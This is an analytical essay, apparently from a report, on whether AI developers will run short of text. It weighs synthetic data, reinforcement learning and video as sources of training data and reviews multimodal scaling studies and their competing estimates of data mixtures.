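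The most powerful remedy is to check the output. A program can run the code that a model wrote and discard whatever fails its tests. The remaining examples are better than the model's average output, because the tests add information the model didn't supply. No such test exists for an essay or legal advice, so another model usually has to judge the output. *AI in 2030* leaves open how broad and lasting the benefits of synthetic data will be, though it notes a widespread belief that the newest frontier models rely on it heavily. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a February 2026 lecture by an NVIDIA researcher for a course at Berkeley, covered both the fear of collapse and the use of synthetic code and reasoning (Tramel, 2026).

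Good synthetic text takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI imagines a developer who uses an existing model with P parameters to write the data for a new one with ten times the training compute. Under the 20-token rule, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. Writing a token normally takes about 2P operations, but Epoch AI assumes that the old model has to reason step by step to write well enough, which raises this tenfold to 20P. Training the new model on that token takes 6 × 3.2P, or about 19P, operations. Writing the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total, an increase that growth in compute covers in less than half a year.

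### Practice in place of reading

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. Silver and Sutton, two of the field's best-known researchers, give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then produced a hundred million more by trying out proofs in software that checks every step. Similarly, *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, a language model trained to reason, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers into trillions of tokens of practice.

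Silver and Sutton expect such experience to eventually "dwarf the scale of human data". They argue that a system that copies people can become competent at what people do, but it can't copy new theorems and inventions, which by definition are missing from the record. A fixed method of generating data doesn't help for long either, because a stronger model soon outgrows it, whereas practice gets harder as the learner improves. They also object to having people score the attempts, since human judges will mark down good ideas they don't understand. They would rather base the score on real-world outcomes, such as exam results, a patient's resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material.

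The main reason for doubt comes from Silver and Sutton's own history of the field. Years ago, reinforcement learning produced systems that mastered chess, Go and many video games, but those are closed environments with exact rules and a clear score, and the method didn't carry over to open-ended problems. Silver and Sutton believe that real-world agents built with today's methods will overcome this limitation. So far, the clearest successes have been on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a machine can check.

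Learning this way also takes a lot of compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues this point, and one reason is how little information each attempt provides. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas an attempt at a hard problem may run to tens of thousands of tokens and end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred tries, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little evidence on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

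### How much of training is practice now?

Reinforcement learning initially made up a very small part of training compute. According to *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, developers could multiply it by 10 or even 100 before they doubled a model's overall training compute. They have been scaling it up since then. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL environments and RL for science*, describe the labs as "laser focused" on it. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several labs, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

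Figures for the share of training compute used after pretraining are hard to find. The clearest is for Composer 1.5, a model from the coding company Cursor. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, Cursor said that training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining the base model, so it made up more than half of the total. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from the previous version. Composer 1.5 may well be an extreme case because it specializes in coding, and no comparable figure is at hand for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

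Any such share also depends on whether it measures arithmetic or chip time. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends most of its time writing out attempts. At 25% and 10%, respectively, reinforcement learning would take 71% of the chip time if both stages performed the same amount of arithmetic.

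If these shares keep growing, human text could stop being the main source of training data for frontier systems without video ever taking its place.

### Interaction data made of text

An agent's practice on a computer is interaction data, since the agent acts and the result affects what it does next. This data can still consist entirely of text and code. When an agent fixes a bug, for example, it reads a report, opens some files, changes a few lines and runs the tests. The tests print an error message, which it reads before trying again. Most of this record follows conventions that people invented, even though no person wrote it.

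Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case. Suppose an agent is booking a flight, and at each step it takes in a screenshot of 1,024 tokens and writes 100 tokens of reasoning and commands. By token count, 91% of this record is images. But the screenshots show menus, prices and labeled buttons designed for human readers, and nothing about how objects move or fall. Reinforcement learning also normally adjusts the model only on the tokens it produced, which here are the 9% that are text.

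Silver and Sutton's agents would eventually also run telescopes, laboratory robots and health monitors, whose readings are non-text world data by any definition. But feedback can take much longer in the physical world. Software tests finish in seconds, while it may take months to learn whether a health assistant's advice improved anyone's sleep. As long as that difference lasts, developers can give agents far more practice per day in text and code than in the physical world.

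## Is there more to learn from raw sensory data than from text?

Developers can cope with a shortage of text in several ways that don't involve video, but they might still use video if it contains information that models can't get from text. Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of the view that it does, argues for it by comparing a large language model with a four-year-old child.

### The four-year-old's bytes

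LeCun gives his numbers in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024). A large language model of that time trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, that makes 20 trillion bytes, and someone who read for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second. That gives

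text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child has received about 58 times as much data as the model. LeCun rounds this to 50 in a written version that Le (2025) reproduces in the blog post *Model Distillation*. In that version, LeCun also calculates the 20 megabytes per second from two eyes, with a million nerve fibres per eye and 10 bytes per second per fibre.

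The ratio depends heavily on these inputs. A computer needs about two bytes to store a token's number in the model's vocabulary, but about four to store the text itself. At four bytes each, DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens come to 132 trillion bytes, so the child has received only nine times as much data. Some estimates of the optic nerve's data rate are also far lower, at 1 to 10 megabits a second. At 10 megabits a second, the child has received 72 trillion bytes, about half as much as DeepSeek-V4.

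LeCun has since revised his figures, removing the child's fiftyfold lead over text. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that at a Paris conference in 2026, he put the child's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds far more text than that, but 10¹⁴ bytes is close to the size of a current training set.

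Counting tokens instead of bytes reverses the result. The child's 16,000 hours come to 14.7 billion tokens at 256 tokens per second, or 1.7 billion at 30 text-token equivalents per second. Even the higher figure is less than a six-hundredth of the 10 trillion text tokens in LeCun's comparison.

### Does redundancy make video worthless?

The usual reply to LeCun is that more raw bytes don't necessarily mean more useful information. Most of what a child sees in one second was there the second before, whereas language is already highly compressed, as Lex Fridman said to LeCun in their interview.

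LeCun's answer, in the text that Le copied, is that this kind of learning needs redundancy. Static on an old television has almost none, since no dot helps to predict the next, so it contains nothing to learn. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out at the other end, the earlier video frames help to predict the later ones. A model that learns to make those predictions has learned that objects continue to exist while out of sight.

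The redundancy of video is therefore a sound objection to using byte counts to measure how much can be learned from it. By that measure, an hour of static would rank above an hour of rolling balls. But the objection doesn't show that there is little to learn from video.

A bigger problem for LeCun is that developers already have plenty of video. V-JEPA 2, a video model he championed at Meta, trained on more than a million hours of it, according to the abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025). That is as much as 60 four-year-olds have seen, yet LeCun still says that no machine can do what a house cat does. If he is right, developers are short of methods for learning from video.

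LeCun largely agrees. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he recalls that he worked on video prediction for at least ten years and was surprised when the same idea worked so well for text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of video. When a camera pans across a room, a model may predict that a wall is coming, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. LeCun proposes having the model predict an abstract summary that leaves out such details.

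Children also learn by experimenting. LeCun says that infants work out gravity at around eight to ten months, when they systematically throw toys off their highchairs to see them fall. A helium balloon then fascinates them because it doesn't fall. A model trained on recorded video can't run this experiment, however many hours of video it gets.

### People who have never seen

People blind from birth receive none of the visual bytes in LeCun's calculation. They still learn to speak, reason, do mathematics and find their way around a city, and acquire most of the concepts sighted people have. They can even know that ripe bananas are yellow and that orange is closer to red than to blue, facts they can learn only from other people's words.

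This is strong evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on the bandwidth of the eyes, but much weaker evidence that text is enough, because a blind child still hears, touches, moves and handles objects. LeCun's broader position doesn't depend on vision either. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated.

Children also need little language. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College site, calculates that a child hears at most 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. DeepSeek-V4 trained on about 250,000 times as many. LeCun's supporters can reasonably argue that children make up the difference with their senses. But evolution may also have given children brains that learn more from each example, in which case adding video to today's training methods wouldn't close the gap.

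### What writers leave out

Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and now runs the company World Labs, argues that text lacks a certain kind of knowledge. In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she calls today's language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and says they lack spatial intelligence, which people use to park a car by imagining the shrinking gap to the kerb, or to catch a bunch of keys.

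People rarely write this knowledge down, and often couldn't if they tried. A bread recipe tells the cook to knead the dough until it is smooth, but not how hard to press or how the dough should push back. In this sense, text is a lossy description of reality.

Li's historical examples are less convincing. She says that text alone can't capture feats like Eratosthenes's measurement of the Earth. He noticed that the sun cast a shadow at an angle of 7 degrees in Alexandria when it cast none in Syene. The cities are therefore 7 degrees apart, so the Earth's circumference is about 51 times the distance between them. Eratosthenes may have needed spatial imagination to find this method, but a reader who has never seen either city can learn it from a few lines of text.

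Losing detail can also be useful. LeCun told Manyika that the root of intelligence is to keep the information that helps with prediction and drop the rest. His example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. By that standard, much writing leaves out the right details. Physics textbooks, contracts and computer programs contain most of what matters for using them, but bread recipes omit what a robot would most need to know.

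Li doesn't think more footage alone would fix this. She says the internet already has plenty of images and video, but that researchers still need algorithms that can recover three-dimensional space from flat frames. They also lack a training objective as simple as next-token prediction. Current models cut video into sequences of tokens, which she thinks makes easy tasks, such as counting the different chairs in a short clip, needlessly hard.

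Some of the necessary data may also be missing. In Axios' *AI's next act* (2025), the president of Encord, a training-data supplier, says that world models need massive amounts of data on how agents perceive and interact with their surroundings. Ordinary web video seldom records what the person behind the camera was trying to do. World Labs has since bought SceniX, whose co-founder discusses using simulation to train robots. The discussion appears in Li, Li and Casado's *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026).

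### Levine's explanation of why text won

In his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, theorizes that language models overtook video models by copying representations that people had already formed and expressed in writing. He recalls the hope that a model trained on video would come to represent the physical world through experience, as people do. Language models could copy the results without discovering how people had learned them. Levine compares this to a very indirect way of scanning human brains, which yields a crude copy.

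In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine gives the example of a camera pointed out of the window, recording clouds, water, cars and people. To predict the footage, a model could study how pedestrians behave in crowds, or it could study ice particles in the clouds, which alone could take decades. If the training score weighs every pixel equally and clouds fill half the frame, predicting the clouds counts as much as predicting everything else. Someone describing the same view in writing would probably mention the people and skip the ice particles.

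Levine's theory fits the history well, including LeCun's surprise. It also implies, as Silver and Sutton argued, that a model can't copy what nobody has written. But copying can't explain everything models could do by 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces, along with the model, two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, which Astra couldn't have copied from its training text. The extra ability most likely comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't require sensory data.

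Levine also does not conclude that text is enough for robots. He expects a robot to learn more from what it sees than a passive video model does, because it has a task and can ignore whatever doesn't matter for it. Similarly, someone who knows they will have to play tennis will learn more useful things from a year of watching sport than someone who finds out only at the end. In a second essay, *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that substitutes such as simulations and videos of people can supplement real robot data but not replace it. He says that readers who thought the answer was obvious were split about evenly between agreeing and disagreeing with him.

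### Most of the paying work is at a desk

Developers also have a commercial reason to favour language and code. In the same interview, Patel put AI companies' combined revenue at $20–30 billion a year and the value of the world's knowledge work at $30–40 trillion, so AI revenue was at most 0.1% of that value. These were rough figures from September 2025. Revenue has grown since, but even ten times as much would be at most 1%, so developers can grow for years by selling AI for knowledge work alone.

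The companies' announcements show the same focus. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra with testimonials from a maker of coding agents, a legal AI company and a trading firm. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 features the payments company Stripe, where the model migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

Revenue is a good guide to what developers will train on in the next few years, but it doesn't measure how much there is to learn from sensory data. Revenue could also shift toward physical work, a huge market that AI has barely entered and that will look more attractive as competition drives down the price of desk work. LeCun's new company, AMI, is targeting factories, engines and other industrial systems, and reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round.

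### Which predictions have the models of 2026 overtaken?

In the 2024 interview, LeCun listed four essentials of intelligence that language models lacked or had only in a primitive form: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said the models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan".

That is no longer true of reasoning and planning. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. The head of the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 said Astra had effectively reached human level on it.

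Astra's training data included video in some form, but Claude Opus 5, which trained on no video or audio, scored 73.2% on the same FrontierMath tier. So a model can evidently learn to reason without training on video.

LeCun could reply that he wasn't talking about these systems. In a 2025 remark quoted by Language Log, he said that "just scaling up" language models wouldn't produce human-level AI, and he told Manyika that a model that generates many candidate answers and picks the best is no longer a pure language model. Developers have added a great deal to next-token prediction, above all reinforcement learning, which supports his claim that predicting text wasn't enough. But much of what they added was practice in text and code, so it doesn't support his claim about data.

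LeCun also argued that long answers must go wrong. If each token has a probability p of being an error, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000 of having no errors. The software company Lokad objected in 2024 that this would matter only if there were a single correct answer. The formula also assumes that a model can never fix a mistake, which coding agents routinely do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens, which would be practically impossible if errors accumulated as LeCun expected.

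Language models now partly meet LeCun's requirement for memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding and recalling particular passages in texts of 500,000 to one million tokens. Fable 5 plays the card game Slay the Spire better when it can keep notes in files, and it gains three times as much from them as an earlier Claude model did. The notes do much of what LeCun wanted memory to do, but they are stored outside the model, and writing them doesn't change its parameters.

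In November 2025, Li made the bolder prediction that AI could not effectively speed up medical discovery without spatial intelligence. Seven months later, Anthropic reported that its protein designers had done parts of their drug-design work about ten times faster with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. They found strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. But Mythos 5 used specialised protein-design tools, which are usually models trained on protein sequences and structures. So a language model can benefit from non-text data by using another model that was trained on that data. In a different test, Mythos-class models used reasoning alone and beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell.

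### The physical world is still the weak point

LeCun's remaining examples are physical. In 2026 he pointed out that there were still no domestic robots and no Level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. In 2024 he had asked why an AI system can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can, or clear the table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. Few roboticists would dispute this gap. Levine's median estimate for when a robot will be able to run a household is 2030. But the gap has several possible causes, including robot hardware and the danger of mistakes on the road, so it doesn't prove that AI falls short because it lacks video data.

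It's harder to say how well current models understand space. Li wrote in 2025 that the best models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating an object. She added that they couldn't navigate mazes or predict basic physics. Fable 5 has since finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, which includes several mazes, using only screenshots, with no map or navigation aid. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. These results make Li's broadest statements look out of date.

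They don't settle the matter, though. The characters in FireRed move one square at a time on a flat grid where nothing rolls, spills or topples, and a design program stores exact measurements that a camera image doesn't provide. OpenAI's launch results for Astra cover code, screens, documents, mathematics and science but include no test of judging distances or predicting motion in real footage. The small language model that Hwang and colleagues trained on YouTube clips did get better at image and video tests, so the clips taught it something that text and still images had not. It is still an open question whether a frontier system would also improve.

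At an MIT symposium in October 2025, LeCun predicted that within three to five years world models would be the dominant AI architecture, and that nobody in their right mind would use language models "of the type that we have today", as Axios quotes him. His deadline falls between October 2028 and October 2030. The leading general-purpose systems are still language models with a great deal of further training.

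The outcome may be hard to judge because language models are changing too. Brown University (2026) reported LeCun's view that world models will have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, which language model developers tend to ignore. But OpenAI and Meta both say their training data includes large amounts of images, audio and video. If such companies also train their models to predict video and the results of actions, LeCun could call an OpenAI model a world model while OpenAI still calls it GPT. His forecast will clearly have failed if, in October 2030, most AI users still rely on models that learned mainly by predicting text.

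## What happens when one model is trained on text and video together?

Developers often build a multimodal model by training a finished language model further on images, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from the images and what it had already learned from text. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by building native multimodal models, which are trained on text and other data together from the first step. Their experiments are the most detailed public evidence on whether text and video help or hinder each other in one model.

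### Adding raw video to text

These models learn by predicting the next text token and by denoising images. In the main experiment, a text-only model trained on about 520 billion text tokens, and each multimodal model trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens came from raw video without captions, from captioned images, or from a mixture of the two that also included video labelled with actions.

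Tong and colleagues measured text prediction by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 15 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On ordinary web text, the model trained with raw video did slightly better than the text-only model. The model trained on the full mixture did slightly worse than the text-only model, and the one trained with captioned images did worst. On a second collection, less like the training text, all the multimodal models did a little worse than the text-only model, and the video model again did best among them.

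Adding raw video did little or no harm to text prediction. But the video was added without removing any text, so the multimodal model used about twice as much compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget would have to train on less text to make room for the video, and this comparison doesn't measure how much that would hurt text prediction.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much more compute a model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model when it also trains on images, though not video. The model needed 4.7% more compute in total when the multimodal data was a tenth the size of the text data, 9.8% more at two-tenths, and 16.9% more at three-tenths. Adding the multimodal tokens without changing the model or the amount of text would have taken 10%, 20% and 30% more. The multimodal data therefore offset some of the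 compute it required, perhaps because it contains some text of its own.

The design of Tong and colleagues' models also protected performance on text. In each layer, text and visual tokens share an attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, but they have separate feed-forward networks, which process each token by itself. The video therefore never changes the text feed-forward network, which is a large part of what the model uses for text. A version with a single shared feed-forward network did worse on both text and images.

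In a smaller experiment with 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion visual tokens, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that video made text prediction slightly worse, raising perplexity by 0.052, or well under 1%. Perplexity fell by 0.211 when the images were plain coloured backgrounds, which contain no useful information about the world. So the slight improvement from raw video in the larger experiment doesn't prove that the model learned anything about the world that helped it with text.

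### Are the pictures or the captions to blame?

Tong and colleagues suspect that captions, rather than pictures, caused the small losses on text. Captions are short and read quite differently from web pages. Of the three caption collections they compared with ordinary web text, the two that differed most from it also harmed text prediction more, but this is only a correlation across three collections.

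In a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the images directly. They trained pairs of models on the same text and captions, but in one model of each pair they replaced every image with blank padding. Across six model sizes, the loss on plain text differed by at most about 0.1%, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. Scores on 15 general language tests were also close, so the images evidently didn't harm performance on text.

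Both models in a pair had the captions, so the comparison can't show their effect. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) provide some evidence of it in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*. They estimate that a token of captioned-image data improves text prediction only 0.44 times as much as a token of plain text. For a token from a web page that mixes images with ordinary paragraphs, the figure is 0.77.

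Training on real images did help with one kind of text, spatial reasoning tests written entirely in words. The largest model trained on real images scored 44.3% on these tests, against 39.9% for an otherwise identical model trained on blank ones. One test requires the model to write out the moves that rearrange a set of stacked blocks, and a single illegal move counts as failure. The model trained on real images solved 27.6% of these problems, and the other model solved 21.0%. The advantage didn't grow steadily with model size, however. It was 3.6 points for a model with 128 million active parameters and only about 1.2 points for models with 590 million and 874 million.

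### What text does for images

Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of text and image data, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved image generation, while adding images to a fixed amount of text barely changed text prediction.

Training on text improves image generation scores partly because the usual tests measure how well a picture matches a written prompt, and a model that understands text better will follow the prompt better. But Han and colleagues found that text also improved denoising when there was no prompt. They raised the amount of text from zero to 200 billion tokens while keeping visual tokens at 50 billion, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training of the attention mechanism that text and images share.

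Text is a poor substitute for images in other tasks. Liew and colleagues estimate that a plain text token is worth about 1% of a token of captioned-image data when a model is learning to predict image captions.

Unlabelled video can help a model answer questions about images as well as generate video. Tong and colleagues trained some models on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of either raw video, captioned images or plain text. All of them answered questions about images better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions.

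### Navigation from 1% of the data

The same pattern appeared in navigation. The model receives four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, such as a distance and an angle, and generates the next view. To plan a route, software samples 120 sequences of movements and has the model generate the frames each would lead to. It then averages the five sequences whose last frames look most like a picture of the destination.

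A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of raw video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Even plain text helped, though less than video. In other runs of 200 billion tokens each, performance nearly stopped improving once navigation data reached 1% of the total.

The experiment shows that general data can replace most of the specialised data for this task, though one percent is still 2 billion tokens, or nearly 8 million frames at 256 tokens each. The rest of the data also included videos with written descriptions of physical actions, so the navigation recordings weren't the model's only source of information about how actions change a scene. The task is fairly forgiving, since the camera moves through a scene and nothing has to be grasped or pushed.

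### Why images may need ever more data

To find out how much of each kind of data a larger model would need, Tong and colleagues trained models of many sizes at several fixed compute budgets. For each budget, they looked for the size that gave the lowest loss on text and the size that gave the lowest loss on images. As the budget C grows, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D grow as powers of it:

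N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1

The exponents add up to 1 because training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For text, the exponent was 0.47 for model size and 0.53 for data, so extra compute should go about equally into a bigger model and more data. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63, so more of the extra compute should go into data.

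Text and images share one model, so the comparison that matters is at the same N. If N grows as Cᵃ and D grows as Cᵇ, then D grows as N to the power b/a:

text: 0.53 / 0.47 ≈ 1.13, so D ∝ N¹·¹³

images: 0.63 / 0.37 ≈ 1.70, so D ∝ N¹·⁷⁰

images relative to text: N¹·⁷⁰ / N¹·¹³ = N⁰·⁵⁷

Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore multiplies the best ratio of vision data to text data by 100⁰·⁵⁷, or about 14. At a trillion parameters, the factor is 1000⁰·⁵⁷, or about 51.

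These factors are so large because text and images share a model. If each had its own model and the same compute, the ratio would grow only as C⁰·¹⁰, or fourfold for a millionfold increase in compute. A shared model has to be as big as text requires, which is too big to be efficient for images without far more image data.

The factor of 51 also depends on a long extrapolation. Tong and colleagues report results at budgets of around 10²¹ operations, about 1/500,000 of what xAI used for Grok 4. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. If the true data exponent for images were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the factor at a trillion parameters would be 13.

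### How a mixture of experts divides the work

A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This gives the model more parameters without more compute per token. It also narrowed the gap between text and images. Tong and colleagues measured a data exponent of 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images in such models, which gives

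text: 0.59 / 0.41 ≈ 1.44

images: 0.64 / 0.36 ≈ 1.78

images relative to text: N⁰·³⁴

The best ratio of vision data to text data is about 5 times as high at 100 billion active parameters as at 1 billion, and about 10 times as high at a trillion. Active parameters are the ones a model uses on a given token. A trillion-parameter model that uses a sixteenth of its parameters on each token has about 60 billion active, so its best ratio is only about 4 times as high as at 1 billion.

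The researchers also measured which experts handled text and which handled images. Their model had 256 experts, used 16 for each token and trained on a trillion tokens, half of them plain text. They called an expert a text expert if text tokens were sent to it more than three times as often as image tokens, and a vision expert if the reverse was true. Text experts clearly outnumbered vision experts, even though training penalized uneven use of the experts. Text experts dominated the early layers, while later layers had more vision experts and more experts that handled both.

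This fits the scaling result that text benefits more from extra parameters and images benefit more from extra data. Another possible reason is that a separate encoder had already processed the images, which left less for the experts to do.

### Two studies that don't find the gap

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 experiments on mixtures of text, images and audio for *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, using mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion total parameters. They found a data exponent of 0.50 for both text and images. These exponents imply that the best ratio of vision to text data stays the same as models grow.

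Wu and colleagues got a third answer in their scaling study, where both text and multimodal data favoured bigger models over more tokens. The data exponent was low for both, at about 0.35 for text and between 0.31 and 0.38 for multimodal data, depending on the mixture.

These exponents alone don't determine what share of the data should be visual at a given model size, so the last column of the table shows what the share would be at a trillion parameters if it were 30% at 1 billion.

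| Study | Data exponent for text | Data exponent for vision | Growth of the vision-to-text ratio | Visual share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary models | 0.53 | 0.63 | 51 times | 96% |
| Tong and colleagues, mixtures of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | 10 times | 82% |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 30% |
| Wu and colleagues, scaling study | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 0.6 to 1.6 times | 20% to 41% |

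A likely reason for the disagreement is that the three teams didn't measure the same thing. Tong and colleagues scored how well a model denoises still images. Khandelwal and colleagues turned each image into a series of codes from a fixed vocabulary and scored how well the model predicted the next code, with the caption text included in the same score.

Wu and colleagues scored only the text that accompanies images, and much of that score reflects how well a model predicts language. When they replaced the images with blank ones in a follow-up, the score rose by only about 3% to 8%. So it is not surprising that their exponents for multimodal data were close to those for text.

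The teams also counted parameters differently. Khandelwal and colleagues included the embedding tables, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. If their text, image and audio tokens have separate entries, these tables hold about 45% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 13% in the largest, which could distort the apparent effect of model size.

Each layer of their models also had 16 experts to choose from instead of 256, and the experts didn't specialise in text or images. That may be why text and images interfered with each other. They estimate that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Text helped their models understand images but made them worse at generating images, which is the opposite of what Tong and colleagues found. Audio had little effect on either.

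Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time to see which closes the gap. Until someone does, the factor of 51 is best read as a result about denoising still images with one design, not as a forecast of how much video frontier systems will need.

### Should images come at the start or later?

Han and colleagues argue that images work less well when a developer adds them to a finished language model than when they are included earlier in training. If the timing made no difference, text could remain the foundation and visual data a late supplement. They trained each model on a trillion tokens, starting with zero to 800 billion tokens of text alone and then switching to an even mixture of text and images. The later the images arrived, the worse the models did at nearly all visual tasks. Delaying the images improved text performance only modestly, and the benefit levelled off after about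 600 billion tokens.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models that started visual training late also had less visual data. A model trained first on 800 billion text tokens had room in its budget for only 100 billion visual tokens, compared with 500 billion for a model that mixed the two from the start.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues trained models on different amounts of text, then gave each the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. Models trained on more text first had weaker signals in their visual feed-forward networks and gave less attention to image tokens. They call this "vision laziness". A model that is already good at language can often guess a caption or an answer, so it has less to gain from the picture.

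Liew and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the total amounts of text and captioned images fixed and changing only the order. Mixing the two from the start gave better results on text, while adding the images late gave better caption predictions. But the late start's advantage on captions was 40% smaller in a model with a billion parameters than in one with 300 million, and it didn't lead to consistently better scores on visual tests. Its disadvantage on text was about the same at both sizes. In the most extreme schedule, the models finished on captioned images alone, and their ability to predict ordinary text collapsed.

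This evidence favours introducing images early in training, at least for larger models, as Moonshot AI also found with Kimi K2.5. Images don't need to make up a large share of the data, so a native multimodal model can still learn mostly from text.

### Small models and ready-made eyes

Most of these results come from models with no more than a few billion active parameters, and many depend on an image encoder that someone else already trained. Tong and colleagues used SigLIP 2 by default and kept it frozen, so their training never changed it. A simple classifier applied to SigLIP 2's output can already identify 86.3% of the pictures in ImageNet, and Tong and colleagues' model improved on that only slightly.

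*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured what a visual encoder contributes by having models predict the same text with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. In a small model without an encoder, the loss on text about scanned documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training. Replacing the document with a grey image never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all of the improvement came from better language modelling.

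With a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, giving the model the real image raised its accuracy on digits in the documents from 62% to 90%. Without the encoder, the real image raised accuracy by two to three percentage points. The encoder mainly helped the model recognize how the parts of an image are arranged, which includes reading text. An encoder of the same design that started from random parameters gave no such help over the 8 billion tokens Ge and colleagues tried.

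The 520 billion multimodal tokens in the main experiment don't include the images and text SigLIP 2 was trained on. A model that had to learn vision from scratch would need more visual data than those figures suggest, and it would lack the human categories that SigLIP 2 brings even to raw video. Tong and colleagues also tried raw pixels, and text prediction was at least as good with them, so the finding that images do little harm to text doesn't depend on the encoder, although their scaling law is based on SigLIP 2.

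Small models without an encoder have the opposite problem, because they may make visual data look less useful than it is. Google's Gemma 4 12B also has no separate encoder, but Ge and colleagues found that it gets roughly ten times as much information from a document's layout as their own small models do, and nearly as much as models with encoders. Its developers had far more training data. The gain on spatial reasoning in Wu and colleagues' models, none of which had an encoder, might therefore be larger in a frontier system.

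This research largely leaves out motion. Video sampled at one frame per second shows little of how things move, and Tong and colleagues derived their scaling law from still images. It remains unclear whether video needs more data than photographs, because its frames are so alike, or less, because each frame helps to explain the next.

### What share of the training would be visual?

The best mixtures reported at this scale are mostly text, measured by share of tokens. Han and colleagues settled on 70% text, 25% images for the model to describe and 5% images for it to generate. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out a mixture for a hypothetical model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, giving equal importance to text, images and audio. Text still made up about 65% of the mixture, partly because they assumed a supply of only a trillion different image tokens.

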